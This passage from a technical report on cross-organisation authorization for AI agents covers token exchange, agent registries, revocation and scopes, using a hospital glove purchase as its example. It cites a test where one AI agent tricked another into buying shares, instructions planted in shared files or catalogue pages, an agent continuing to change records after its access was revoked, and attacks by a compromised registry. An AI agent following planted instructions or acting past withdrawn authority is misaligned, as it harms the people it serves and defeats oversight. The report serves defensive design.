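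AWS says that code in a microVM cannot reach other customers' workloads, but its customer here would be the procurement platform, and both hospitals would be the platform's tenants. Whether the hospitals were kept apart would depend on how the platform assigned sessions. If it handled both hospitals' orders in one session, their data would share a microVM and perhaps a model's context. A microVM also can't protect the hospitals' records if the agent inside it can access a database that mixes them.

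AgentCore also offers Instances, which runs agents on virtual servers in the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* states that this option has a different security model from the microVMs. In AWS's example, reported by InfoQ (2026), several specialised agents work on code, tests and documents in a shared directory. This makes cooperation easier, but one agent could plant instructions in a file that another will read. AWS encourages customers to combine the two options, with a coordinating agent in a microVM sending longer jobs to an instance. If the procurement platform did this, it would have to check what separates the two hospitals' jobs on the instances, because the guarantee of one microVM per session would not apply there.

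## How can authority cross from one organisation to another?

To buy gloves, the hospital has to let something cross the boundary of its trust domain. The supplier's ordering system accepts only tokens issued by the supplier's own authorization server, so it won't accept the sourcing agent's token, which the hospital's server issued.

The supplier could give the agent a permanent key. That would be a standing credential like those the Drift thief stole, and the supplier might not find out when Dana left her job or the hospital retired the agent. Alternatively, the two authorization servers could cooperate, so that the hospital's server vouches for each request and the supplier's server decides what to allow.

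### From one authorization server to the next

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for passing authority between organisations, based on token exchange. In August 2026 the draft was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard, much further along than the individual drafts on recording chains.

The two organisations have to prepare for it. Typically, the supplier records which public keys belong to the hospital and sets a policy of accepting grants that the hospital signs with the matching private keys. Suppose the sourcing agent has since chosen an offer, and the hospital's purchasing system has approved it as order 4471. The agent then takes six steps:

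1. It finds the authorization server that protects the supplier's ordering system, either from its own settings or from information the ordering system publishes.
2. It sends its token to the hospital's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
3. The hospital's server checks the request against its policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server.
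5. That server checks the grant and issues an access token of its own.
6. The agent uses the new token at the ordering system.

In simplified form, the grant from step 3 might be:

```
{
  "iss": "hospital-login",
  "aud": "supplier-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "submit-order-4471",
  "exp": "14:11"
}
```

This grant is not an access token. Its audience is the supplier's authorization server, so the ordering system would reject it. It lasts one minute, like the grant in the draft's own example. The supplier's server verifies the signature, confirms that the grant is addressed to it and looks for Dana in its own records. If it can't identify her, it must refuse the request, and it may also refuse for reasons of its own. Otherwise it issues a token such as:

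```
{
  "iss": "supplier-login",
  "aud": "supplier-orders",
  "sub": "hospital-buyer-17",
  "scope": "create-order-4471",
  "exp": "14:20"
}
```

Dana is now identified as "hospital-buyer-17", the supplier's name for her account, and the scope is written in the supplier's terms. Schwenkschuster and colleagues call this rewriting "claims transcription" and allow either server to do it.

The glove order also requires authority to pass in the other direction, because the ordering agent has to read a delivery address that the hospital holds. Using the same procedure in reverse, the ordering agent can exchange the token it received for a grant addressed to the hospital's server, which then decides whether to let the agent read that one address. Including a single address in the order would be simpler.

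Anyone who copies the grant can present it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest giving it a short life, accepting it only once, or requiring the agent to prove its identity to the supplier's server. They also recommend naming only one authorization server as the audience, so the recipient can't use the grant at another company.

A thief might instead steal a token inside the hospital and use it in step 2 to get into the supplier's systems. The hospital's server can prevent this by checking that the program making the request is entitled to use that token. The draft recommends this check but doesn't require it, because some deployments can't support it.

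The supplier's server should also avoid issuing refresh tokens, because an agent with one could keep obtaining access from the supplier after Dana had logged out or the hospital had withdrawn her permission. Without a refresh token, the agent must return to the hospital once its grant has expired or, if the grant is single-use, has been used, and the hospital can then refuse.

### When two services share a login

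The chaining draft leaves many details open. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) fills them in for a common case, in which two services already let people log in through the same identity provider. An identity provider, such as the hospital's login system, confirms users' identities for other services.

Suppose hospital staff use their hospital login both for the procurement platform and for an outside company's contract archive. The platform's sourcing agent needs last year's glove contract. With ordinary OAuth, Dana would approve the connection on a page at the archive. The platform and the archive would then have a direct link that the hospital's login system could not see. The draft routes the request through the login system instead:

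1. Dana logs in to the platform, which receives signed proof of her identity from the hospital's login system.
2. The platform sends this proof back to the login system and asks for a grant addressed to the archive's authorization server.
3. The login system checks the hospital's policy and issues the grant.
4. The archive's authorization server validates the grant, finds Dana's account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

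Dana sees no approval page at the archive because the hospital's administrators decided in advance. This spares her another request that she might approve without reading, and gives the administrators one place to see and control these connections. But Dana may not realise what her agent can now read, and one carelessly written policy could open the archive to every agent on the platform.

One of Parecki and colleagues' use cases is an AI agent that uses external tools. If the archive offered its contracts through a Model Context Protocol tool server, that server would be the resource server. The archive's authorization server would issue a token that names the tool server as its audience, so the tool server could make the audience check that the protocol requires.

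The method works only if both services trust the same identity provider to identify the user. The supplier meets this condition if Dana signs in to its web shop with her hospital account. If she has a separate password for the shop, the shop has no existing reason to accept the hospital's statement about who she is, so the two organisations need their own agreement. The method also starts from proof of a user's login, so it suits an application Dana has logged in to better than an agent several hops away from her.

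Shared login services also risk confusing one user with another. If one service issues identities for both hospitals, each hospital might have a user number 1042, and an archive that ignored the tenant could show Dana the rival's contracts. Parecki and colleagues therefore require a user's identifier to be unique in combination with the issuer and, where the issuer serves many tenants, the tenant. The OAuth working group has adopted their draft, but it is at an earlier stage than the chaining draft.

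### What the supplier has to decide

The hospital's signature shows that its authorization server issued the grant, but not that Dana wanted gloves or that her laptop agent understood her. The supplier has no access to the hospital's logs, so it can't check either point there. This may not matter for a routine order. The supplier mainly needs to know that the hospital will take responsibility for the order, so it can treat the hospital as its customer and leave it to verify the earlier hops. For an unusually large order, the supplier could telephone the hospital's purchasing department.

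The supplier must decide for itself which customers a hospital may act for. Dana's hospital and its rival both buy from this supplier. If the supplier's authorization server identifies buyers by email address alone, a compromised server at Dana's hospital could sign a grant naming a buyer at the rival. The signature would be genuine, so the supplier would open the rival's account. To prevent this, the supplier must link each hospital's keys to that hospital's accounts and reject any grant from that hospital that names another customer's account. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that accepting a grant requires trust in the issuer's authority as well as its keys, but they leave the supplier to configure the limits on that authority.

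Permissions can also grow as they cross the boundary. The hospital's server must verify that the agent requests no more power than its existing token grants. The supplier's server then chooses from its own list of scopes. If the closest match is as broad as `orders.write`, the agent gets more power than Dana gave it, even though the hospital's server checked the scope correctly.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues say only that both sides need to agree on what translated claims mean, and do not define a format for them. A supplier with broad scopes could enforce the narrower limit in its ordering system or refuse the request. The hospital may not be able to detect the problem from the access token, which can be a string that only the supplier's systems can interpret. The two organisations should therefore agree on how to translate each scope before any agent places an order.

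### How much of the chain should the hospital disclose?

A full account of the chain would show the supplier which software the hospital uses, who does its buying and how much they may spend. Schwenkschuster and colleagues let a server remove such details before they leave its trust domain. In their example, a bank sends a payment company a customer's $10,000 transaction limit, which the company needs for its checks, but removes the statement that the customer has a premium account.

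With the gloves, the spending limit is the detail to remove. The supplier doesn't need it, because the purchasing system has already approved order 4471. For this order, the hospital might disclose:

| Information | Disclose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's customer account | Yes | The supplier needs to know whom to bill |
| Order number, product, quantity and address | Yes | The supplier can't fill the order without them |
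| Dana's name | Usually not | A code that stays the same lets the supplier notice unusual orders from one buyer |
| The sourcing agent's identity | Yes | The supplier may need to block it |
| The laptop agent's identity | Usually not | It reveals the hospital's internal systems |
| Spending limits | No | They would weaken the hospital's position on price |
| A reference number for the hospital's log | Yes | Both sides can match their records in a dispute |

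The reference number lets the hospital keep the full chain private and produce it later if the supplier delivers 200 boxes and Dana says she asked for 20. The number is useful only if the hospital keeps the log and agrees to show it. The supplier also has to rely on the hospital to stop orders from a faulty laptop agent, because the supplier can't identify those orders itself.

Removing data before it leaves an organisation is safer than relying on the recipient to protect it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues warn that organisations may interpret privacy requirements differently, leaving users unsure who holds their data. They advise organisations to compare their privacy policies when setting up the trust relationship.

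### Proof that doesn't depend on a login

The supplier may want its own evidence that a grant comes from the hospital's sourcing agent and not from a program that stole it. SPIFFE, the standard for program identities, can provide this through federation, in which two trust domains exchange the bundles of public keys that verify their certificates. With the hospital's bundle, the supplier can check the certificate for `spiffe://hospital/procurement/sourcing-agent` much as the hospital's own services do.

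Trust domains need distinct names. If both hospitals had called theirs "hospital", a supplier that federated with both would have two sets of keys for the same name.

Federation establishes an agent's identity and leaves its authority to other systems. The certificate contains nothing about Dana, the gloves or order 4471. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose protocols for agents in different organisations. They object that SPIFFE identifies a running program without recording who wrote its code, how its permissions narrow or how far it may delegate. These gaps are reasons to combine SPIFFE with other methods. For example, the supplier could use the certificate to authenticate the agent and the hospital's grant to determine what the agent may do.

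A verifiable credential can carry a wider range of facts. It is a signed statement about a subject, which the subject keeps and shows to whoever needs it. A health authority could issue one stating that an agent buys for a licensed hospital, and any supplier that trusted the authority could check the signature, even if it had never dealt with that hospital.

Zou and colleagues would use such credentials when agents look for one another. Ordinarily an agent describes its own abilities, and others have to believe it. In InterSAGE, the provider of each tool signs a credential for each agent that may use it, and the distributor of each skill, meaning a reusable package of code, signs one for the skill. Before dealing with the agent, another party checks four things:

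- The issuer's signature is valid.
- The credential names the agent that is presenting it.
- The tool or skill needs no permission beyond the agent's maximum.
- The credential has not expired, and its issuer has not revoked it.

The second check stops an agent from using a credential copied from another agent. But a credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer, so although the supplier no longer needs an agreement with each hospital, it must still decide which health authorities, tool providers and distributors to trust.

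### Why consumers' agents are harder to place

The hospital and the supplier have a contract, or can sign one. It can identify the customer, specify who may order, define each scope and specify who pays if an agent orders too much. It can also make up for some of what the supplier can't verify. If the hospital has agreed to honour every order its server signs, the supplier can ship the gloves without knowing whether the laptop agent understood Dana.

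Connecting each pair of organisations separately becomes expensive as the number of partners grows. If 50 hospitals each buy from the same 40 suppliers, they need 2,000 connections. A shared platform can reduce that number, and large organisations have staff to maintain the rest.

Suppose a customer asks an agent on their phone to buy gloves from a shop they have never used. The customer runs no authorization server and has no contract with the shop, so no organisation vouches for the agent. Ordinary OAuth can still work if the customer opens an account at the shop and approves the agent there. However, the customer has to repeat this at every new shop, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

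A shared login could partly solve this problem. Many shops could let customers sign in through a large email provider, and Parecki and colleagues note that their pattern can extend from workplaces to customer accounts. The email provider could then issue the same kind of grant that the hospital's login system issues for Dana. But it would also learn which shops its users' agents visit and could refuse to deal with some of them. The approach wouldn't work at shops that don't accept the provider's logins.

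### Registries for agents

A third possibility is a central registry that any person or business can join. China's seven-part guidance on agents, GB/Z 185-2026, covers registration, identity codes, discovery and tool calls. In any such scheme, the shop can use an identity code to identify the calling agent, but it still needs to know whether a customer has authorised the purchase.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a registry that also controls who may contact whom, and they built a working version. Its central service, called the Provider, would handle the glove purchase like this:

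1. The shop registers its ordering agent. It uploads a supply of one-time public keys and a contact policy, which states which agents may make contact and how many of those keys each may use.
2. The customer registers through a service that confirms they are a real person, then registers the phone agent.
3. The phone agent asks the Provider how to reach the ordering agent. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends the address and one of the keys.
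4. The phone agent contacts the ordering agent directly. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret.
5. The ordering agent uses the secret to encrypt a token for the phone agent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and it works only for that agent.

The agents can then communicate without the Provider until the token expires. A policy can use patterns to match groups of agents, such as every calendar agent at one company, and the most specific matching rule applies. A shop open to the public would have to admit nearly every agent, so its policy would mostly limit repeated contact and block agents that had caused trouble.

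Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of hostile agent. SAGA stopped seven, including one with no valid certificate, one that had stolen another agent's token and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long it could act and how many requests it could send. The researchers wrote the attacks to match threats they had designed SAGA to handle, and they assumed the Provider was honest.

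SAGA's controls add little time to a task. In tests, pairs of agents scheduled meetings, filed expenses and wrote a blog post, with the agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, while the language models took between 27 and 364 seconds. The agents completed every task. Part of the delay depends on the token's request limit. With a limit of ten, an agent that sends 100 requests must go to the Provider ten times for a key. A limit of 100 would avoid nine of those trips, but a hijacked agent could then send 100 requests before anyone could refuse it a new key.

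The eighth attack matters most for trade between strangers. A SAGA token limits how often an agent may send requests but not what it may ask for. In Unit 42's test, a research assistant tricked a financial assistant into buying shares, and it could have held a valid token while doing so. The shop's agent still has to judge each request, and the token does not show that the customer approved the purchase.

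InterSAGE puts more information in the registry. Its Global Agent Registry would sign an identity card for each agent, covering four facts that different parties control: who developed the agent, which code it runs, who operates it and where it runs. The card also states the agent's maximum permissions. When two agents meet, each side checks the other's card. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are their maximum permissions and *P* is what the receiving agent's own policy allows, the session permits only

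*S* = *P* ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂,

that is, what all three have in common. This keeps a careless policy from granting more than either card allows. But the formula suits agents with similar jobs better than a buyer and a seller. If the phone agent may only place orders and the ordering agent may only accept them, they have no permission in common and the session allows nothing. A broad permission that both hold, such as access to the network, would let the session go ahead but would say nothing about gloves.

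InterSAGE also forbids agents from delegating authority to another tenant. Dana's sourcing agent could open a session with the supplier's ordering agent but couldn't give it a narrower version of her authority, so her authorization chain would end at the hospital's boundary.

Zou and colleagues present their design as a framework and leave performance tests and deployment results to later papers. Their method for agreeing on a shared secret needs correction or explanation, because the two agents calculate the secret from four values that they send each other, and an eavesdropper who saw all four could calculate it too. The secret is safe only if a separate encrypted connection protects the exchange. SAGA avoids this weakness because each agent's calculation uses a private key that the agent never sends.

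### The case for and against a central registry

The best argument for a central registry is that it lets strangers deal with each other. Zou and colleagues argue that a common root of trust removes the need for each pair of organisations to make a separate trust agreement. In the earlier example, 90 registrations could replace 2,000 exchanges of keys, although each pair would still have to agree on prices and responsibility. Consumers gain more, because they have no practical way to make trust agreements themselves. A registry that verifies people can also link a phone agent to a person responsible for it, so a defrauded shop has someone to pursue.

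The best argument against it is that everyone then depends on one operator. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what happens if an attacker controls parts of SAGA's Provider. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru had helped design SAGA, which makes their criticism of it more persuasive. They identified six kinds of attack and carried out several. A compromised Provider could:

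- admit users without checking that they are real people, so nobody could trace their agents
- hand out extra one-time keys to agents that a contact policy excludes
- discard an owner's request to shut down an agent while reporting success
- copy users' email addresses and login details
- keep a legitimate user from registering or block permitted contact between agents

The last of these could be permanent for a consumer. SAGA allows each person only one identity, so a corrupted registration might keep someone out even after the operator repaired the system. Unlike a hospital, which could rely on its contracts, a consumer might have no other recourse.

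Even an honest registry raises privacy concerns. In SAGA, a user's public identifier is their email address, and each agent's name includes it, so a shop's agent would receive the address of every customer whose agent contacted it. The Provider would also see which agents asked to reach which shops.

Laws and colleagues tested several defences. The strongest defence copies the Provider's functions to several machines and requires enough of them to agree on each operation, so a few compromised machines can't decide alone. It handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA. The system kept about 95% of its original capacity when the Provider's logs were monitored, and about 85% when selected agents sent test requests. These two methods detect misconduct but don't prevent it, so they help little once someone has copied a database of email addresses. A mixed design reserves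 the strongest protection for the most sensitive agents and can keep the average delay to about twice SAGA's.

These results favour limiting a registry to confirming that a real person or business stands behind an agent, while shops and customers' own systems decide what the agent may buy. A compromised registry could still admit impostors or exclude people, but it couldn't create permission to spend a customer's money. The hospital and its supplier need a registry less, because their authorization servers can exchange keys directly.

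Competing registries would reduce dependence on one operator, but they would have to recognise each other's agents. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several Providers, but that someone still has to design the protocols between them. InterSAGE allows for a federation of registries, but this is also untested. Until such links exist, a phone agent in one registry may be unable to deal with a shop in another.

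## How can authority be withdrawn, and what does tighter control cost?

Suppose Dana cancels the glove order at 14:15, when three grants are still live. Her laptop agent's grant runs until 17:00, the platform's sourcing agent has one until 14:30, and the supplier's ordering agent has one until 14:20. If nobody revokes them, the sourcing and ordering agents will lose their authority within 15 minutes, but the laptop agent could keep making new grants for almost three hours.

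### Waiting for a grant to expire

Expiry needs no message to anyone. Each service compares the time in the token with its own clock, so the method works across organisations and during an outage. Its cost is whatever the agent does between the withdrawal and the expiry time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this exposure as

*V* = *v* × *L*,

where *v* is the agent's speed and *L* is the token's remaining lifetime. A person who sends one request a second can send 60 in the last minute of a token's life. An agent that sends 100 a second can send 6,000.

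In a chain, lifetimes can also add up. The token exchange standard does not closely tie a new token's expiry to the old one's, so an agent can exchange a token just before it expires and receive another with a full lifetime. In this illustration, each token lasts 60 minutes and an agent makes each exchange with one minute left:

| Token | Issued | Expiry with a fresh 60 minutes | Expiry capped at the parent's |
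|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Second | 14:59 | 15:59 | 15:00 |
| Third | 15:58 | 16:58 | 15:00 |

Access lasts 178 minutes without the cap and 60 with it. Exchanges closer to the deadline would bring the uncapped total to almost 180. The long exposure arises when the authorization server checks only that the old token is still valid. If the server also checked whether Dana's permission still stood, it would refuse the exchange at 14:59.

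The cap makes long jobs harder. A two-hour search would stop at 15:00 unless the hospital issued a new grant from the top of the chain. Shorter tokens also mean more renewals. An agent that works for an hour needs 12 five-minute tokens, and it stops if the server is unavailable when one runs out.

### Lists, online checks and signals

A revocation list names credentials that services should refuse even though they have not expired. Each service downloads the list periodically, so it can still accept a withdrawn credential until its next download. Revocation lists also usually cancel a whole credential, whereas Dana may want to withdraw one grant to the sourcing agent without cancelling the certificate the agent uses for everyone else.

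With an online check, the purchasing system queries the authorization server about a token's validity each time an agent presents it. The answer is current, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that every check adds a network request. If the service also has to check each parent grant, the delay grows with the depth of the chain. At an illustrative 20 milliseconds per parent, five hops would add 100 milliseconds to every action. Services can save time by reusing an answer for a while, but they are then relying on old information again.

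The issuer can instead notify services when something changes. The lack of such notices made the Drift theft worse. Okta, which sells identity software, notes that Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August 2025, three days after Drift's credentials stopped working. The stolen data included 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, and cancelling Drift's credentials did not disable them.

The Shared Signals Framework is a specification for sending signed security events between organisations. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines types of event, such as the end of a user's session. If the hospital and the supplier used both, a withdrawal would take these steps:

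1. The supplier's authorization server subscribes to events from the hospital's server.
2. The hospital ends Dana's session, and its server signs an event that reports this.
3. The hospital's server sends the event at once (push), or the supplier's server collects it at its next request (poll).
4. The supplier's server checks the signature, finds the account that corresponds to Dana and tells the ordering system to refuse her agents.

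An event about a session is too broad for one cancelled order, since Dana may have other work in progress. The two organisations also need a way to match an event to a particular grant. The receiver could go further and destroy the agent's keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that holds them in secure hardware and deletes them when it receives a signal that the login system has revoked the agent's access.

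A revocation signal can arrive without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with Keycloak, an open-source login server whose support for Shared Signals is still experimental. They set up 16 machines, including eight gateways that controlled access to files and a database. Two receivers accepted revocation events, and each passed them to four gateways.

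When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 test calls after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation event and reported success to Keycloak, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The share of calls allowed, 112 of 225, depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

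In another test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With working gateways, it made 31 more calls, all of which failed. With the fault, it made 344 calls, which changed files or database records 145 times. A backup that polls for missed events might not have helped, because Keycloak had already marked the event as delivered.

Liu, Yu and Zhang would call a revocation complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and a separate check has found no forbidden changes during a set period. This takes extra work and covers only the gateways on the list. For the glove order, the hospital could at least wait for the purchasing system to confirm the revocation before telling Dana that her agents have stopped.

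### How much does each method limit?

Parakhin, who works at Okta, compared four methods in a simulation. One agent took 100 actions in each unit of simulated time, called a tick, and the issuer withdrew its permission at the start:

| Method | Setting | Actions after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Token lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Periodic online check | One check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Pushed signal | Arrives after 5 ticks | 500 |
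| Limit on uses | Token works for 50 actions | 50 |

A limit on uses caps the number of actions however fast the agent works. The size of its advantage depends on the settings, since a token that lasted half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the calculation for online checks assumes a network delay of one tick and the calculation for signals assumes five.

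No method was best in every case. The ranking changed in another simulation, where an agent suddenly began to misbehave and a monitor withdrew its access. About 11 actions got through with periodic checks, 16 with a limit on uses, 108 with pushed signals and about 2,950 with expiry.

A limit of 50 uses would require renewal for 2% of actions, and a limit of ten for 10%. These figures are calculated, not measured on a working service. The limit applies to each permission separately, so a chain of agents can exceed it in total. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could pick the most harmful actions available. For Dana, one order worth €3,000 matters more than 49 catalogue searches, so Dana needs a spending limit as well as a limit on uses.

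### What should stop when Dana cancels?

Stopping the laptop agent does not stop everything it has started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a remote worker that keeps running after the original program has exited, its token has been revoked and the user has been told that the job was cancelled. A queued message is enough for the worker to finish the job. In both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to honour, but the work may already be too far along to stop.

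At 14:15, Dana's order could have left several things behind:

| What remains | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| The sourcing agent's token | The purchasing system must learn of the withdrawal and refuse the token |
| An order waiting in a queue | The system must check permission again just before it sends the order |
| Gloves the supplier has reserved | The hospital must ask the supplier to release them |
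| Prices and addresses an agent has saved | Each system that holds a copy must delete it or block its use |
| An order the supplier has accepted | The hospital must cancel it or return the gloves under the contract |

Subagents should stop by default, since their only reason to act was Dana's request. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses, describes a design that makes them stop even if a cancellation message is lost. A parent agent must keep proving that it is active, and when the proofs stop, its children's credentials expire after a limited time. However, a brief network failure could also stop legitimate work.

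Queued actions need a check when they take effect. Zhu and Wang propose giving each original grant a version number. When Dana cancels, the hospital retires that version, and every service that can take a lasting action blocks anything that relies on it. The services also account for messages still in transit, because two queues can both look empty while a message travels between them. If a service can't report what it still holds, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

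They tested this with scheduled actions that were due after a cancellation. The action went through in two runs that only cancelled the job and in one that retired the grant without a barrier. Runs that retired the grant and used a barrier blocked it. The tests used the researchers' own software and no outside service, so they are stronger evidence for the logic than for its reliability in practice. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found similar gaps in six widely used agent frameworks, where pausing or cancelling a run did not reliably prevent its actions. An external gate could close these gaps, adding about one millisecond per write.

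Saved data is the hardest to withdraw. An agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after its credential stops working, as Parakhin notes. Zhu and Wang likewise say their method does not guarantee that information is erased. The hospital can delete its own agents' notes if it has labelled them by task, but it can only ask the supplier to delete the delivery address. The supplier may have to keep some records for its accounts.

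### When an agent has more than one source of authority

The sourcing agent may also act for others. Suppose the hospital's stock agent, which keeps the storerooms supplied, has separately given the sourcing agent permission to order supplies. If Dana's cancellation disabled the sourcing agent altogether, those orders would stop too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this situation. They draw each grant as an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that can be reached by following arrows in the graph *G* from an original source of authority. Withdrawing the grant *e* should then remove access from

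*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

which means the agents that could be reached before the withdrawal and can't be reached after it. The sourcing agent keeps its access, because the stock agent's arrow still leads to it. An agent that depended only on Dana loses access, even if it belongs to another organisation.

The rule avoids two errors. Cancelling everything below a withdrawn grant cuts off shared agents that still have permission, and cancelling only within one organisation misses agents elsewhere. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested both approaches in 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, an open-source agent framework. Over 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling everything below the grant gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and cancelling only within one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. However, they designed the workflows and defined the right result by their own rule, so these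 figures don't measure how often real systems would go wrong.

When two grants are withdrawn together, the program has to remove both arrows before it looks for a surviving path. If Dana and the stock agent both withdraw their grants, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find that the other grant still supports the sourcing agent, and will wrongly leave its access in place. In randomly generated graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of combined withdrawals.

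Checking the signatures that prove a result took a median of 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. A service does this once per withdrawal and can then reuse the stored result. VERA does not send withdrawal notices, so it still needs a signal or an online check to do that.

The rule seems wrong in Dana's case. She has cancelled her order for 20 boxes of gloves, but the sourcing agent still has the stock agent's permission to order supplies. If it uses that permission to complete her order, every access check will pass and the gloves will arrive, even though the only person who wanted them no longer does.

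The rule gives the right result for the agent but does not cover the job it is doing. Zhu and Wang address this by recording which grant each piece of work relies on. Work that began under Dana's grant must stop when she withdraws it, unless the system makes a new decision to continue that exact work under another grant. The stock agent could take over the 20 boxes if it needed them, but the sourcing agent could not switch grants by itself.

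Other cases need a different rule. If the hospital requires both Dana and her manager to approve a purchase, one surviving approval should not be enough, and VERA excludes such arrangements. If Dana cancels because the sourcing agent is following planted instructions, the agent could keep following them under its second source of authority. The hospital should block the agent itself, whoever else relies on it. A cancel button should therefore distinguish between "stop this order" and "stop this agent".

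### Central issue or narrowing by the holder?

The choice of how agents pass on authority affects how easily anyone can take it back. Either an authorization server issues a new token at every hop, or each holder narrows its own token, as macaroons and Biscuit allow:

| | Server issues every token | Holder narrows its own token |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | One request to the server per hop | A short calculation per hop |
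| Server outage | No new hops, but existing tokens work until they expire | New hops continue |
| Speed of withdrawal | The server can refuse the next exchange at once, but issued tokens need a signal or check | Nobody may know which copies exist, so services must recognise and refuse the original grant |
| Privacy | The server learns of every hop | The server need not learn of later hops, but the final service can read the restrictions |
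| Stolen issuing key | The thief can create tokens with any scope | The same |
| Hijacked agent | It can get only the tokens that the server allows | It can make any number of copies within its own limits |

Letting an agent narrow its own token, rather than exchanging it at a server, usually saves little of a task's total time, because the language model takes far longer than the permission check. AIP, whose agents narrow their own tokens, and SAGA, whose agents depend on a central service, each added less than 1% to task time in their tests. The two systems do different work, so these results don't directly compare the two methods. Delay matters more when an agent starts many short-lived helpers. For example, if each helper needed one exchange, and the server handled them one at a time at 50 milliseconds each, the exchanges for 100 helpers would take five seconds.

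An agent that can pass on authority without contacting the server can do so during an outage, but it can also do so after the server has withdrawn that authority. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation's description of this problem as "largely unsolved". An online check at the final service would catch the withdrawal, but agents would again depend on the server, and the issuer could see where and when each agent used its token.

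The two methods can work together. The hospital's server could issue a short-lived first token, which the agents could narrow themselves while they search catalogues. The purchasing system would check online only before placing an order. During an outage, searches would continue and orders would wait. That is sensible for gloves, but a hospital that urgently needed blood supplies might prefer to accept orders without the check and review them later.

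### How many hops?

A limit on delegation depth keeps a chain short enough to check and cancel. It also limits exposure when a server fails to cap expiry times, since two hops can add at most two extra lifetimes. The limits proposed so far are low, at three delegations in AIP and five hops in the `delegation_chain` draft. Neither is based on a test of how many hops agents need.

A limit on delegation depth does not limit the number of agents. If every agent may start ten helpers, three hops can produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents, all within the depth limit. An organisation that wants to limit the number of agents has to count them separately. A strict limit on delegation can also lead an agent to do everything itself with a wider set of permissions, or to lend its own token to another program, which hides the hop from the record.

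The delegation limit has to hold across trust domains, but Okta warns that a rule such as "two-hop max" rarely does. If the supplier's server issues a new token and restarts the count at zero, an agent that had one hop left at the hospital could gain several more. To prevent this, the two organisations would have to agree to preserve the hop count, or the hospital could forbid further delegation in the grant it sends.

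### How fine should a scope be?

A broad scope such as "manage procurement" lets the sourcing agent search, order, change suppliers and cancel other people's orders. The agent rarely has to stop and ask for more permission, but an attacker who plants an instruction can misuse all of these permissions. A narrow scope such as "order up to 20 boxes of nitrile gloves from supplier A" limits the possible misuse, but if supplier A has only 18 boxes, the agent has to ask again before ordering the other two elsewhere.

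That friction reduced the number of tasks agents completed in the AgentCap tests when no attack was present, although the system's other defences may explain some of the drop. Administrators also have more scopes to maintain. NIST notes that broad, role-based permissions remain in use despite years of effort to replace them.

Some researchers want software to choose the scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens scoped to the meaning of the task. If Dana wrote "order gloves for ward 6", the system would select the permissions that seemed closest to that request. MiniScope, another system in the survey, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan.

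Automatic matching saves Dana from reading a list of scopes, but it can select too few or too many. The job stops when a needed scope is missing, so someone notices, whereas an extra scope lets the job succeed and stays hidden until an agent misuses it. An overall accuracy score would combine the two errors, so an organisation should measure them separately and prefer the narrower choice when the system is uncertain.

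Untrusted text can also mislead the matcher. A catalogue page could describe the task as "order gloves and update the supplier's bank details". Conseca, also in the survey, derives its rules only from material that someone has designated as trusted. For the glove order, the trusted material would be Dana's request and the hospital's purchasing rules. Ordinary code should then ensure that no match includes a permission that Dana lacks or that the hospital never gives to agents.

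### When should a person approve?

Human approval can catch problems that a scope can't express. The purchasing system can check that an order costs less than €3,000, but Dana can see that 200 boxes make no sense for one ward. Human approval might also have stopped the share purchase in Unit 42's test.

The benefit depends on Dana paying attention. NIST compares frequent permission requests to a known attack on logins, in which a thief sends repeated notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. With agents, Dana can get into the habit of approving requests without reading them even when there is no attacker, and the log will then show that she approved an order she never really considered. NIST relies on this comparison and gives no figures for how quickly people stop reading agents' requests.

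Approval also takes extra time. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA, an OAuth-related method that asks a user for consent on a separate device, can keep up with autonomous agents. For example, if Dana's agents asked 200 times a day and she spent 15 seconds on each request, she would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals, which is longer than it would take to order the gloves herself.

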